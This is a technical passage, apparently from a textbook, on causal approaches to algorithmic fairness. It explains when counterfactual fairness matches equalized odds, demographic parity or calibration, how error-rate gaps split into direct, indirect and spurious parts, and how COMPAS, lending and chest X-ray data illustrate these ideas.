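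The all-else-equal comparison is easy to define for a classifier, because anyone with access to the program can change the entry for A and run it again. Running this test requires no theory of race, but we need one to decide whether passing it rules out discrimination. If we instead give each group its own typical features, the average effect of race on the classifier's decisions is the difference in approval rates. For the lender that follows credit ratings, the all-else-equal effect is zero, while the difference in approval rates is 30 percentage points.

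## Choosing the criterion by how the data arose

Counterfactual fairness is hard to check because nobody can observe how a lender would have treated the same applicant as a member of another group. Group criteria rely on approval rates and error rates, which are easy to measure, but these criteria conflict with each other. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take counterfactual fairness as the goal and ask which group criterion can stand in for it. They conclude that equalized odds is the right substitute in some datasets and demographic parity in others, depending on the causal graph of the data.

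They chose this goal partly because courts also reason about causes. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a case about capital punishment in Georgia, the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough evidence of discrimination and required evidence that racial considerations had played a part.

### The rule for equalized odds

A counterfactually fair decision uses only features that A does not affect, which we can call the *unaffected features*. Whether such a decision satisfies a group criterion depends on the paths between A and these features. By Anthis and Veitch's Theorem 2, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds if and only if every such path is either

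- blocked by a variable other than Y, or
- open, with Y on it.

Conditioning on Y closes an open path that runs through Y, and a path blocked elsewhere stays blocked. The equivalence fails if some open path avoids Y, because conditioning on Y does not close it. It also fails if a path is blocked only because Y is a collider on it, because conditioning on Y opens that path.

Under the same theorem, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when no open path connects A to the unaffected features. It is equivalent to calibration, introduced earlier as predictive parity, when the unaffected features block every open path between A and Y.

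Equal opportunity, which Anthis and Veitch list as "false negative error rate balance", has the same condition as equalized odds, but the condition only has to hold among people with Y = 1. This matters when the causal structure differs between repayers and defaulters.

The equivalences rest on three assumptions:

1. **Faithfulness** between A, Y and the part of the features that the decision uses. Without it, a decision could respond to A and still satisfy the criterion because effects cancel.
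2. **No causes of A in the graph.** Group membership shares no hidden cause with the features or the outcome.
3. **A purely spurious link between A and Y.** Once we know a person's group and their unaffected features, the remaining features carry no further information about the outcome. In symbols, Y is independent of X given A and the unaffected features.

The third assumption is the most restrictive. The features-first graph, A → credit rating → Y, violates it because the rating is informative about repayment even when we know the group. The outcome-first graph, A → Y → X, violates it too. The theorem therefore covers datasets in which group and outcome are associated because of how the data were recorded or collected, but not those in which a disadvantage really lowers a group's repayment rate through its features. Anthis and Veitch call this a main limitation.

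For equal opportunity, faithfulness also has to hold within the group of people with Y = 1. Otherwise a lender could satisfy equal opportunity by using group-specific thresholds, as in the opening example, without being counterfactually fair.

### Three ways to get a biased dataset

Anthis and Veitch apply the theorem to three contexts.

| Context | Example | Path between A and the unaffected features | Matching criterion |
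|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Features → true outcome → recorded outcome ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Patients enter the data if they had a lab test, which depends on illness and on social status | Features – Y → selected ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group | Features → selected ← A | Calibration |

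Under measurement error, the recorded outcome is a collider, so it blocks the path unless we condition on it. A counterfactually fair decision therefore satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds does condition on the recorded outcome, so the decision fails that criterion because of the mislabelled cases.

Under selection, the collider is the variable that records whether a person is in the dataset. Everyone in the data has the same value of it, so the analyst has conditioned on it without choosing to, which opens the path through it. If selection depends on the outcome Y, this path passes through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it. If selection depends on the features instead, the path does not pass through Y, and equalized odds fails.

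A dataset with several faults may match none of the three criteria. Suppose race affects the recorded outcome, and whether people enter the data depends on that outcome. Selection then opens the path through the collider at Y, and conditioning on Y does not close it. Read literally, Theorem 2 would still match this case with equalized odds, because the path is open and contains Y. The condition should therefore require Y to be a non-collider on the path.

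### Equal opportunity as what remains of independence

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and group membership affects neither income nor repayment. Half of each group has a steady income. Of the people with a steady income, 80% repay, and of the others, 20% do, so the base rate of repayment is 50% in both groups. If a lender approves exactly the people with a steady income, it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, and its decisions are independent of group membership.

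Now suppose that half of Group 2's repayers, chosen at random, are missing from the data. The lender approved 20 of the 25 repayers who remain and 10 of the 50 defaulters, all of whom remain. The approval rate in Group 2 is now 30/75 = 40%, compared with 50% in Group 1, although the lender has not changed any decisions. The true positive rate in Group 2 is still 20/25 = 80%.

The table compares this case with selection on predictors, in which half of the people in Group 2 who have a steady income are missing instead. Each cell shows the value for Group 1, then the value for Group 2.

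| Data | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| Half of Group 2's repayers missing | 50%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 67% |
| Half of Group 2's steady earners missing | 50%, 33% | 80%, 67% | 20%, 11% | 80%, 80% |

In the second row, demographic parity holds in the population but fails in the data. Equal opportunity is the part of demographic parity's independence condition that still holds after selection. This is the best case for reading equal opportunity causally. It does not contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that no arrow leaves Y, because here an arrow runs from Y to selection.

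An auditor who enforced demographic parity on the selected data would create the inequality that the criterion is meant to prevent. To raise Group 2's approval rate in the data from 40% to 50%, the lender would have to approve one in six of the Group 2 members without a steady income. If the lender applied the new rule to the whole population, it would approve about 58% of Group 2 and 50% of Group 1.

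The result holds only if the missing repayers are a random sample of Group 2's repayers. If the 25 missing people included all 10 repayers without a steady income, every remaining repayer in Group 2 would have a steady income, and the true positive rate in the data would be 100%.

Equal opportunity is a better match than equalized odds when selection depends on the outcome alone among repayers, but also on income among defaulters. Suppose we change the example so that half of Group 2's repayers are missing at random, and half of its defaulters with a steady income are also missing because another bank took over their debts. The false positive rate in Group 2 falls to 5/45 = 11%, so equalized odds fails, but the true positive rates are still 80% in both groups.

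The match between counterfactual fairness and calibration is less exact than the theorem implies. The proof conditions on the unaffected features, whereas calibration conditions on the decision, and people with different features can receive the same decision. Suppose a lender approves people with high incomes, 90% of whom repay, and people with middle incomes, 70% of whom repay. If the data contain 20 high earners and 20 middle earners from Group 1, but 10 high earners and 20 middle earners from Group 2, then 80% of those approved repay in Group 1 and 77% in Group 2. The lender ignores the group and uses only unaffected features, yet it fails calibration. Demographic parity and equalized odds don't have this problem, because any decision based on features that are independent of A is also independent of A.

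### The test on the Adult data

Anthis and Veitch tested the three matches on the Adult income dataset with an artificial sensitive attribute. They randomly assigned each person to one of two groups and changed the recorded race to "Other" for 80% of one group, so that the attribute affected a feature but not income. They then made three biased versions of this unbiased dataset, each by adding one of measurement error, selection on the label or selection on predictors to that group.

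On each biased dataset, they trained a model on the features and the group, then averaged its predictions over the two groups. This averaging predictor, from Wang and colleagues, is counterfactually fair here because the link between group and income is purely spurious. The table gives the difference between the groups on each criterion.

| Gap between the groups | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
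|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, only the matching criterion has a gap close to zero. Under selection on the label, an auditor who checked demographic parity would find a gap of 13 points in a predictor that is counterfactually fair by construction.

In the experiment, the effect of fairness on accuracy also depended on how the bias arose. With selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%). With measurement error, it was 5.9 points less accurate on the biased data and 1.7 points more accurate on the unbiased data. With selection on predictors, the two models were equally accurate.

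Anthis and Veitch prove that under either kind of selection, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind on the unbiased data. For selection on the label, the result also requires the overall base rate to be the same in both datasets. The lending example violates this requirement because the missing repayers lower the base rate from 50% to 43%. A model fitted to the selected data would estimate that 75% of steady earners repay, when 80% actually do.

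Anthis and Veitch built the biases into the data themselves, so their experiment confirms the mathematics and the averaging method but cannot show how often real datasets fit one of the three graphs.

### Hair length in face photographs

The assumption that A has no causes in the graph is doubtful for photographs. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that a recorded sex usually comes before a person's other recorded attributes, but that "sex" in a photograph means visible traits such as a beard or a hairline. Hair length is correlated with these traits but is not an effect of them.

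To measure counterfactual fairness, one study used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, and human annotators removed the poor edits. The study then compared an ordinary classifier for blond hair with one trained to give the same answer before and after such edits. The share of photographs for which an edit changed the answer fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest equalized-odds gap rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. A smile classifier showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and its gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

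A classifier can pass the editing test and still rely on hair length, because the edits don't change hair length. That reliance opens a path from A to the decision that avoids Y, so equalized odds fails, as Theorem 2 predicts. Jung and colleagues prove an upper limit on the equalized-odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier, which depends on how much attributes such as hair length can change its predictions. When they trained classifiers to rely less on these attributes, the classifiers came much closer to satisfying both criteria.

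### When the outcome causes the features

A disease affects an X-ray image, and a reviewer's opinion of a film affects the words of the review. Classifiers for such data infer a cause from its effects. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who introduced the term "purely spurious", show that the direction of causation determines which criterion a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies:

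- If the outcome causes the features, it satisfies equalized odds.
- If the features cause the outcome, and a hidden common cause links A and Y, it satisfies demographic parity.
- If the features cause the outcome, and a purely spurious link between A and Y comes from selection, it satisfies equalized odds.

When the outcome Y causes the features, the protected attribute A and Y are associated without either affecting the other. Any open path from A to the features that A does not affect must therefore run through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it.

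Veitch and colleagues tested the result on text classifiers, using a training penalty to push each one towards one of the two criteria. They planted a meaningless marker in common words such as "the" in a dataset of clothing reviews, where the text reflected the reviewer's score. Switching the marker changed the prediction for 1.4% of reviews with the best classifier trained towards equalized odds, compared with 2.8% with the best one trained towards demographic parity. In another dataset where the outcome caused the text, the demographic parity penalty made predictions *more* sensitive to a change that should not have mattered.

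*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses the same structure to argue for equalized odds on grounds of accuracy. Its example is a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia and sex both affect the image, and they are correlated in the data although neither causes the other. A model can therefore recognise the patient's sex from the image and use it to help predict pneumonia, but it will do badly at a hospital where the correlation is different.

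A model that satisfies equalized odds avoids this problem. Its average loss combines its losses on women and men with and without pneumonia, weighted by each group's share of patients. Under equalized odds for the model's full predictions, the average loss among patients with pneumonia is the same for women and men, and so is the average loss among healthy patients. Changing the proportion of women among the sick or the healthy therefore leaves the overall average unchanged, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate model with this stability satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity wherever pneumonia is more common in one sex.

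They tested this on 21,232 X-ray studies, selected so that women made up 90% of the training patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. An ordinary neural network was the most accurate on data with the same proportions, but its accuracy fell quickly as the proportions changed. A model trained towards demographic parity learned to use sex in the opposite direction. The most stable model, which also came closest to equalized odds, was trained on data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated. Enforcing equalized odds directly worked less well, because it meant comparing the sexes separately among the sick and the healthy in batches of only 64 images.

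The argument also requires that the signs of the disease in the image be separable from the signs of sex. Makar and D'Amour give electrocardiograms as a counterexample, since the same heart condition looks very different in children and adults.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim a much simpler correspondence that doesn't require choosing a criterion by context. They argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. Silva (2024), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither criterion implies the other in general.

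A predictor can be counterfactually fair without satisfying demographic parity when A and the decision share a cause, as with the lender in the opening section that looked only at family wealth at birth. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* that a truly counterfactually fair predictor also need not satisfy demographic parity in selected data. A predictor that is counterfactually fair only according to a model that ignores the selection will satisfy demographic parity in the data, but that parity has no causal meaning.

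When there is neither a shared cause nor selection, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) therefore tests counterfactual fairness by testing demographic parity. This test can provide evidence against counterfactual fairness but cannot establish it.

Silva gives an example with normally distributed features in which demographic parity holds but counterfactual fairness does not. Suppose that scores on the test where men average 60 points and women 50 are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If a university admits people according to how far they score above their own group's average, its decisions are independent of sex and so satisfy demographic parity. But they are counterfactually fair only if a woman who scored 15 points above the women's average would, as a man, have scored exactly 15 points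 above the men's.

The data cannot confirm this, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man. If the correlation between a person's two potential scores is 1, a woman with 65 points would have scored 75 as a man. If it is 0.5, her expected score as a man would be 67.5, but she could have scored well above or below that. Both assumptions fit the same observations, and even an experiment that assigned people's sex could not distinguish them. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as a structural equation that adds the same individual term to each group's average. He thinks Rosenblatt and Witter's proof is wrong because they treat a quantity calculated from the data as a real background cause.

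*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how little independence reveals in the simplest case. A and D each have two values, and A is the only recorded influence on D. If a lender approves 30% of each group, the share of applicants who would have received a different decision in the other group could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. If it approves half of each group, the share could be as high as 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of conditional independences limits this share.

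Anthis and Veitch avoid the problem by assuming faithfulness, which rules out an arrow from A to D that leaves the two independent. The assumption is plausible for a model that nobody has adjusted for fairness, so the matching criterion can be a useful test of such a model. But Anthis and Veitch also propose to *enforce* counterfactual fairness by training a model until it satisfies the matching criterion. This training can produce the cancellation that faithfulness excludes, so the model may meet the criterion while the group still affects its output. Veitch and colleagues had already called the criteria necessary but not sufficient, although in their experiments the matching penalty did make predictions less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

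### Testing for one unfair path

Counterfactual fairness can be too strict in medicine, where sex may really affect the risk of a disease. A model that detects the disease correctly will then make more positive diagnoses in one sex. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, therefore use path-specific counterfactual fairness, which requires only that A have no effect on the decision along the paths considered unfair. In their graph, sex affects an X-ray image in two ways:

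- A → Y → X → D, a legitimate path, since sex affects the disease and the disease affects the image;
- A → X → D, an unfair path, since the model responds to signs of sex that have nothing to do with the disease.

They prove that the effect along the unfair path is zero if there are no hidden common causes and the image is independent of sex given the diagnosis. Images of women and men with the same diagnosis then have the same distribution, so changing sex along that path alone has no effect. This independence also implies equalized odds, because the model sees only the image.

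To get closer to this condition, Tian and colleagues train one network to alter the images slightly while training a second to predict the patient's sex from the altered image and the diagnosis. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, this reduced the difference in true positive rates between the sexes from 5.1 to 1.0 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. On MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays, the difference fell from 5.1 to 2.0 points and accuracy from 85.5% to 84.3%.

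Tian and colleagues treat equalized odds as a direct measure of progress towards path-specific fairness, but the proof shows only that a violation of equalized odds means the images still carry information about sex beyond the diagnosis. Error rates can be equal even when this information remains, since the model may ignore it or its effects may cancel. A check on simulated data, where the true effects are known, is therefore more informative. In that check, the method reduced the effect along the unfair path from 0.284 to 0.027 and kept most of the legitimate effect (0.171 of 0.182). An older method, which trains the model so that a second network cannot predict the sensitive attribute from its output, reduced the unfair effect to 0.038 but also cut the legitimate effect to 0.061.

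## Splitting an error-rate gap into causal routes

Path-specific fairness singles out one unfair route from A to D. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, apply the same idea to error rates. They still measure unfairness by the error-rate gap, but split it into one part for each kind of route, because people may object to some routes and accept others.

The COMPAS score, which US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, shows why it matters to split an error-rate gap into causal routes. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) reports that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. This gap might arise because the score depends on race itself, on prior arrests (which race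 may affect through policing), or on age, which differs between the groups but is not an effect of race.

Error rates cannot show whether a gap comes from a classifier's use of race, prior convictions or age. Suppose that everyone in one racial group is young and has prior convictions, while everyone in the other is older and has none. A classifier that uses only race, one that uses only convictions and one that uses only age then have the same error-rate gap of 100 percentage points.

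### Three steps from one group to the other

The *direct* route is the arrow A → D, and an *indirect* route passes through features that A affects. Zhang and Bareinboim call every other open path *spurious*, including paths through common causes and paths that open only because we condition on the outcome.

A hypothetical lender starts each applicant at a 50% chance of approval, adds 20 percentage points for a long credit history and 30 for living in a city, and subtracts 7 for belonging to Group 2. Past lenders often turned Group 2 away, so group membership affects the length of a credit history. Old settlement patterns link group membership to where people live, but neither affects the other. Among repayers, 75% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 have long credit histories, while 50% of Group 1 and 90% of Group 2 live in cities.

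The lender approves 80% of repayers in each group, so the error-rate gap is zero and the lender satisfies equal opportunity. To split this gap into causal routes, we start with Group 1's repayers and change one thing at a time.

| Whose approval rate | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's repayers as they are | 80% | |
| The same people, entered as members of Group 2 | 73% | direct: −7 |
| The same people, also with the credit histories they would have had in Group 2 | 68% | indirect: −5 |
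| Group 2's repayers as they are | 80% | spurious: +12 |

The lender marks down every member of Group 2, but its preference for cities hides this in the total.

For the general definition, let W be the features that A affects, and let D(a, W(a′)) be the decision a person would receive if the classifier saw group a while W had the values it would have had in group a′. The parts are

direct = P(D(2, W(1)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(D(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

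indirect = P(D(2, W(2)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(D(2, W(1)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

spurious = P(D(2, W(2)) = 1 | A = 2, Y = 1) − P(D(2, W(2)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

If the outcome affects some feature, we hold the outcome at Y = 1 when working out W(2), so the imagined person is still a repayer. When we add the three lines, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the difference between the true positive rates. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious parts in the opposite direction, from Group 2 to Group 1, so their formula has minus signs:

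ER(1→2) = ERdirect(1→2) − ERindirect(2→1) − ERspurious(2→1)

The formula holds for any classifier and any causal model. If a route is absent from the graph after conditioning on Y, its part is zero. A non-zero part is therefore evidence that the route exists, but a zero part doesn't show that the route is absent.

The split helps with the example that Baer and colleagues used against equalized odds. The lender that approved whoever drew a low interest rate accepted 60% of Group 1's repayers and 80% of Group 2's. Group membership had no effect on its decisions, so the whole 20-point gap is spurious. A regulator concerned only with direct and indirect discrimination could ignore it.

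The size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a lender approves 60% of repayers, but raises that rate by 20 percentage points for Group 1 repayers with a long credit history. With the same credit histories as before, it approves 75% of Group 1's repayers and 60% of Group 2's. If we change the group first, the direct part is −15 points and the indirect part is 0. If we change the histories first, the indirect part is −5 points and the direct part is −10. The appendix to the 2018 paper lists four valid versions of the formula, so a regulator would have to choose one in advance.

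### Which parts can be estimated

All the rates in the table come from one expression, in which i, j and k are group labels:

Σ P(D = 1 | A = i, w, z) × P(w | A = j, c, Y = 1) × P(c | A = k, Y = 1)

The first factor comes from the classifier, and the other two come from ordinary data about repayers. Here z stands for the features that neither A nor Y affects, such as region, and the sum runs over all values of w and c. Moving from (i, j, k) = (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2) gives the direct, indirect and spurious parts in turn. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that this works if the background variables C meet three conditions:

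- C contains every feature in z.
- C contains no variable on a causal path from A or Y to W, and no descendant of such a variable.
- C blocks every non-causal path from A or Y to W.

In the lending example, region meets these conditions as long as the length of a credit history does not affect repayment. If it did, the arrow from W to Y would be a non-causal path from Y to W that nothing could block. The conditions therefore rule out the usual lending case, in which group membership affects a credit rating and the rating affects repayment.

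However, an auditor who can run the classifier can measure the direct part as defined above without these conditions. Group 1's repayers already have the features they would have in Group 1, so the auditor only needs to change their recorded group and run the classifier again. The conditions are needed to separate the indirect part from the spurious part.

### Training with limits on each part

To train a fair classifier, Zhang and Bareinboim minimise its prediction error while keeping chosen parts of the error-rate gap close to zero. They add features one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves prediction among those that keep the parts estimable. If all features are discrete, the parts are linear in the approval probabilities, so standard convex optimisation can find the solution. For classifiers with a continuous score, they limit differences in the average score. This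 is an approximation, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the threshold.

Their experiments code reoffending as 1, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. In simulated data with five binary variables, they compared an ordinary classifier with two others, one with the total gap halved and one with each part of the gap halved. Gaps are in percentage points.

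| Classifier | Accuracy | Total gap | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −47.6 | 38.1 |
| Total gap halved | 90.4% | −23.8 | 62.0 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −23.8 | 19.1 |

Halving the total gap made direct discrimination worse, because a larger direct part offset more of the indirect and spurious parts, which were −19.4 and −23.6 in the last classifier. The simulation shows that an error-rate constraint can increase direct discrimination, but not how often this happens on real data.

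In another simulation, which measured true positive rates, they limited a population-level version of counterfactual fairness to 6 points. The direct part was −10.2 points and the indirect part was 9.6. Counterfactual fairness combines all the causal routes, so it too can hide parts that cancel.

On the COMPAS data, an ordinary classifier had a total gap of 7.7 points and an accuracy of 74.6%. Constraining the total gap reduced it to 0.5 points and accuracy to 73.7%. These classifiers used prior convictions, which violates the conditions for estimation, so Zhang and Bareinboim removed that feature to measure the direct part. Without it, the direct part was 6.6 points in size for an ordinary classifier and 1.5 points for one with a constrained total. Constraining the direct part reduced it to 0.1 points, with an accuracy of 72.1%. The direct part can be estimated without the conditions, so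 dropping prior convictions was unnecessary if the aim was only to limit direct discrimination.

### Who decides which routes are allowed

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) splits a 7.9-point racial gap in mortgage denial rates in New York State in 2022 into 1.9 points of direct effects and 6.1 points of indirect effects. The largest indirect effects ran through applicants' debts relative to income (2.4 points), credit scores (1.6) and incomes (1.4). The denial rates are among all applicants, not among those who would repay. Whether the 6.1 points are unfair depends on whether a lender may consider debt, credit scores and income, which the decomposition cannot determine.

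*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) offers two ways to decide which paths are objectionable. Under the "skeptic viewpoint", every directed path from A to D is objectionable unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department might be a resolving variable in university admissions. Under the "benevolent viewpoint", every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, such as a name, that should not affect the decision.

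If there are no resolving variables, the skeptic's rule forbids all directed paths from A to the decision D, which is a causal analogue of demographic parity. If the true outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may affect D only through Y, which is a causal analogue of equalized odds. The lender that bases its decisions on the interest rate satisfies this second analogue despite its unequal true positive rates, because no directed path leads from A to its decisions. Using the credit rating violates it, because the path A → rating → D does not pass through repayment.

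Removing the influence of a proxy may require using it. Suppose living in a certain postcode lowers a person's credit rating by 30 points. A lender that ignores postcodes still penalises that postcode's residents through their ratings. In the linear models of Kilbertus and colleagues, the lender can cancel this effect by adding the 30 points back, but only if it knows the applicant's postcode.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) leaves the labelling of variables to modellers and stakeholders, and calls it a set of "deliberate judgment calls". Chiappa and Isaac show that such judgements can depend on whose responsibility is at issue. If women apply more often to departments with low admission rates, the route through department may be fair as far as the college is concerned, but unfair as far as society is concerned if discouragement shaped the women's choices.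 If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, the arrow from department to admission would itself be unfair.

Like Oneto and Chiappa, they object to error-rate criteria when A has unfairly influenced the recorded outcome. Splitting the gap does not avoid this objection, because every part is conditional on that outcome.

### How much an allowed route may carry

A list of allowed routes does not specify how large their effects may be. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a limit based on business necessity, the legal doctrine that an employer or lender may use job- or business-related criteria even if they disadvantage a group. Under their proposal, forbidden routes must have no effect on the decision, and each allowed route must have the same effect on the decision as on the true outcome.

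The features-first graph shows how demanding this test is. There, 70% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 had good credit ratings, and the repayment rates were 62% and 44%, so the route through the rating produces an 18-point difference in repayment. A lender that approves everyone with a good rating produces a 30-point difference in approvals, and so fails the test even if credit ratings are an allowed criterion. A lender that approved people at random with a probability equal to their chance of repaying (80% with a good rating, 20% without) would pass.

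Plečko and Bareinboim present demographic parity and predictive parity as two ends of a spectrum, where demographic parity allows no causal routes and predictive parity allows all of them. For yes-or-no decisions, their causal condition is stricter than ordinary predictive parity. The lender that approves all applicants with good ratings satisfies predictive parity but exaggerates the effect of the rating.

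They say that societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine which routes are allowed. In their COMPAS example, a hypothetical court allows differences due to age and sex but forbids direct and indirect effects of race. The COMPAS predictions were higher for non-white defendants by 6.0 points through the direct route, 7.7 through the indirect route (criminal records and charges), and 3.8 through age and sex. The figures for recorded reoffending were −0.1, 5.1 and 3.2. The predictions therefore failed the court's test on the direct and indirect routes, while the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 was not statistically significant. This analysis splits the gap in predictions among all defendants and does not condition on the true outcome, so it does not explain the gap in error rates.

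### Unfairness that training adds

A classifier can add unfairness that was absent from its training labels. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) measures *introduced total variation*, the absolute gap between groups in average predictions minus the absolute gap in average outcomes.

In one hiring example, 80% of men and 20% of women have degrees in maths, and the rest have degrees in statistics. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 points. A classifier that must predict "pass" or "fail" is most accurate if it passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, which widens the gap to 60 points. A model that predicts probabilities of 51% and 49% instead keeps the average gap at 1.2 points.

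When the outcome is binary, equalized odds prevents this amplification, because the approval-gap formula implies that the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. Equal opportunity alone does not prevent it, since if the lender in the opening example denied all of Group 2's defaulters, the approval rates would be 56% and 24%, a gap of 32 points, although the base rates differ by 30 points.

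Ashurst and colleagues prove that a causal graph allows training to create an incentive for introduced variation exactly when some feature is both

- useful for predicting the outcome, given the other features, and
- connected to A by an open path.

These conditions are easy to meet. If training rewards accurate probabilities, as mean squared error does, the incentive also requires that A is not already a feature and that adding it would improve the prediction.

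The example for this case is a music course in which men and women are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test. An earlier test is biased, since all talented men pass it but only 90% of talented women do. A model that predicts the final result from the earlier test gives women a 4-point lower chance of passing, on average. Adding gender as a feature removes the average gap because the model can then correct for the bias. In 1,000 randomly generated models that met the graphical conditions for this case, 16% had an introduced gap of more than one point.

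Unfairness can also move from a forbidden route to an allowed one. Suppose reviewers score maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree learns to score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. Gender no longer affects the score directly, but part of its effect now passes through the degree. Deleting the group column had the same result in the earlier lending example. The model would break Plečko and Bareinboim's rule, because the route through the degree had no effect on the reviewers' scores and so may have none on the model's.

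### When the causal graph is uncertain

All these methods require a causal graph, and critics object that nobody can fully check it against data. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that causal conclusions about fairness depend on assumptions about mechanisms and hidden common causes, and that these assumptions may be less certain than the conclusions.

Even a complete causal graph may not determine the split. The credit-rating lender from the opening example approves 93% of Group 1's repayers and 47% of Group 2's. It ignores the group, so the direct part is zero. To calculate the indirect part, we need to know how many of Group 1's 60 repayers would have had a good rating as members of Group 2. In Group 2, 20% of people have good ratings, so 20 of Group 1's 100 members would have had one. If those 20 people all have good ratings now, 14 of them are repayers. If they are the 20 who now have poor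 ratings, 4 are repayers. The counterfactual approval rate is therefore between 7% and 23%. This makes the indirect part negative in either case, between −87 and −70 points, and puts the spurious part between 23 and 40 points.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, automate this kind of reasoning. Their method works as follows:

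1. An algorithm finds the causal graphs that are compatible with the data, allowing for hidden common causes.
2. The analyst removes graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects a person's age.
3. For each remaining graph, the method repeatedly samples hidden variables and causal mechanisms that fit the data, and calculates the effect each time.
4. It reports the interval that contains 95% of the results.

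Other methods deal with uncertainty about the graph itself. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério et al., 2026) calculates fairness measures across many compatible graphs, but assumes no hidden variables. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) needs only a graph of the relations between clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate, and trains a model against the worst case among the adjustments this graph allows.

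On the COMPAS data, some of Rho and colleagues' intervals were too wide to be useful. The indirect effect of sex on the chance of a high score was between −6 and 17 points, and the interval for the spurious effect of age was 42 points wide. For race, the spurious effect was between 23 and 28 points. This interval is narrow because their graph contains no directed path from race to the score, so the spurious effect must account for the entire observed gap of 25 points.

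On that graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim found both direct and indirect effects of race. One analysis compares Black defendants with all others and the other compares white defendants with all others, but the two also assume different graphs. Rho and colleagues kept only one graph for each attribute, so their intervals do not reflect this disagreement. They still consider the spurious effect of race unfair, because an algorithm could infer where defendants live and use that against Black defendants.

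## Whether equal error rates show that no path exists

Researchers analyzing COMPAS disagreed about the causal graph even though they could see each defendant's age, charges and criminal record. An oblivious test uses only the decisions, the groups and the true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues proved that one cannot in general determine the causal graph from these three. They constructed two scenarios that generate exactly the same data but that most people would judge differently.

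### Two scenarios with identical data

Both scenarios involve scores. A score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of A given Y, and any single threshold on such a score gives both groups the same true and false positive rates. A is 1 for Group 1 and −1 for Group 2, and Y is 1 for repayment and −1 for default, which keeps the formulas short. Each group makes up half the population.

In Scenario I, group membership A affects repayment Y, which affects a feature X₂, such as a record of financial activity. The graph is A → Y → X₂.

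- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)), so the base rates are 88% and 12%.
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

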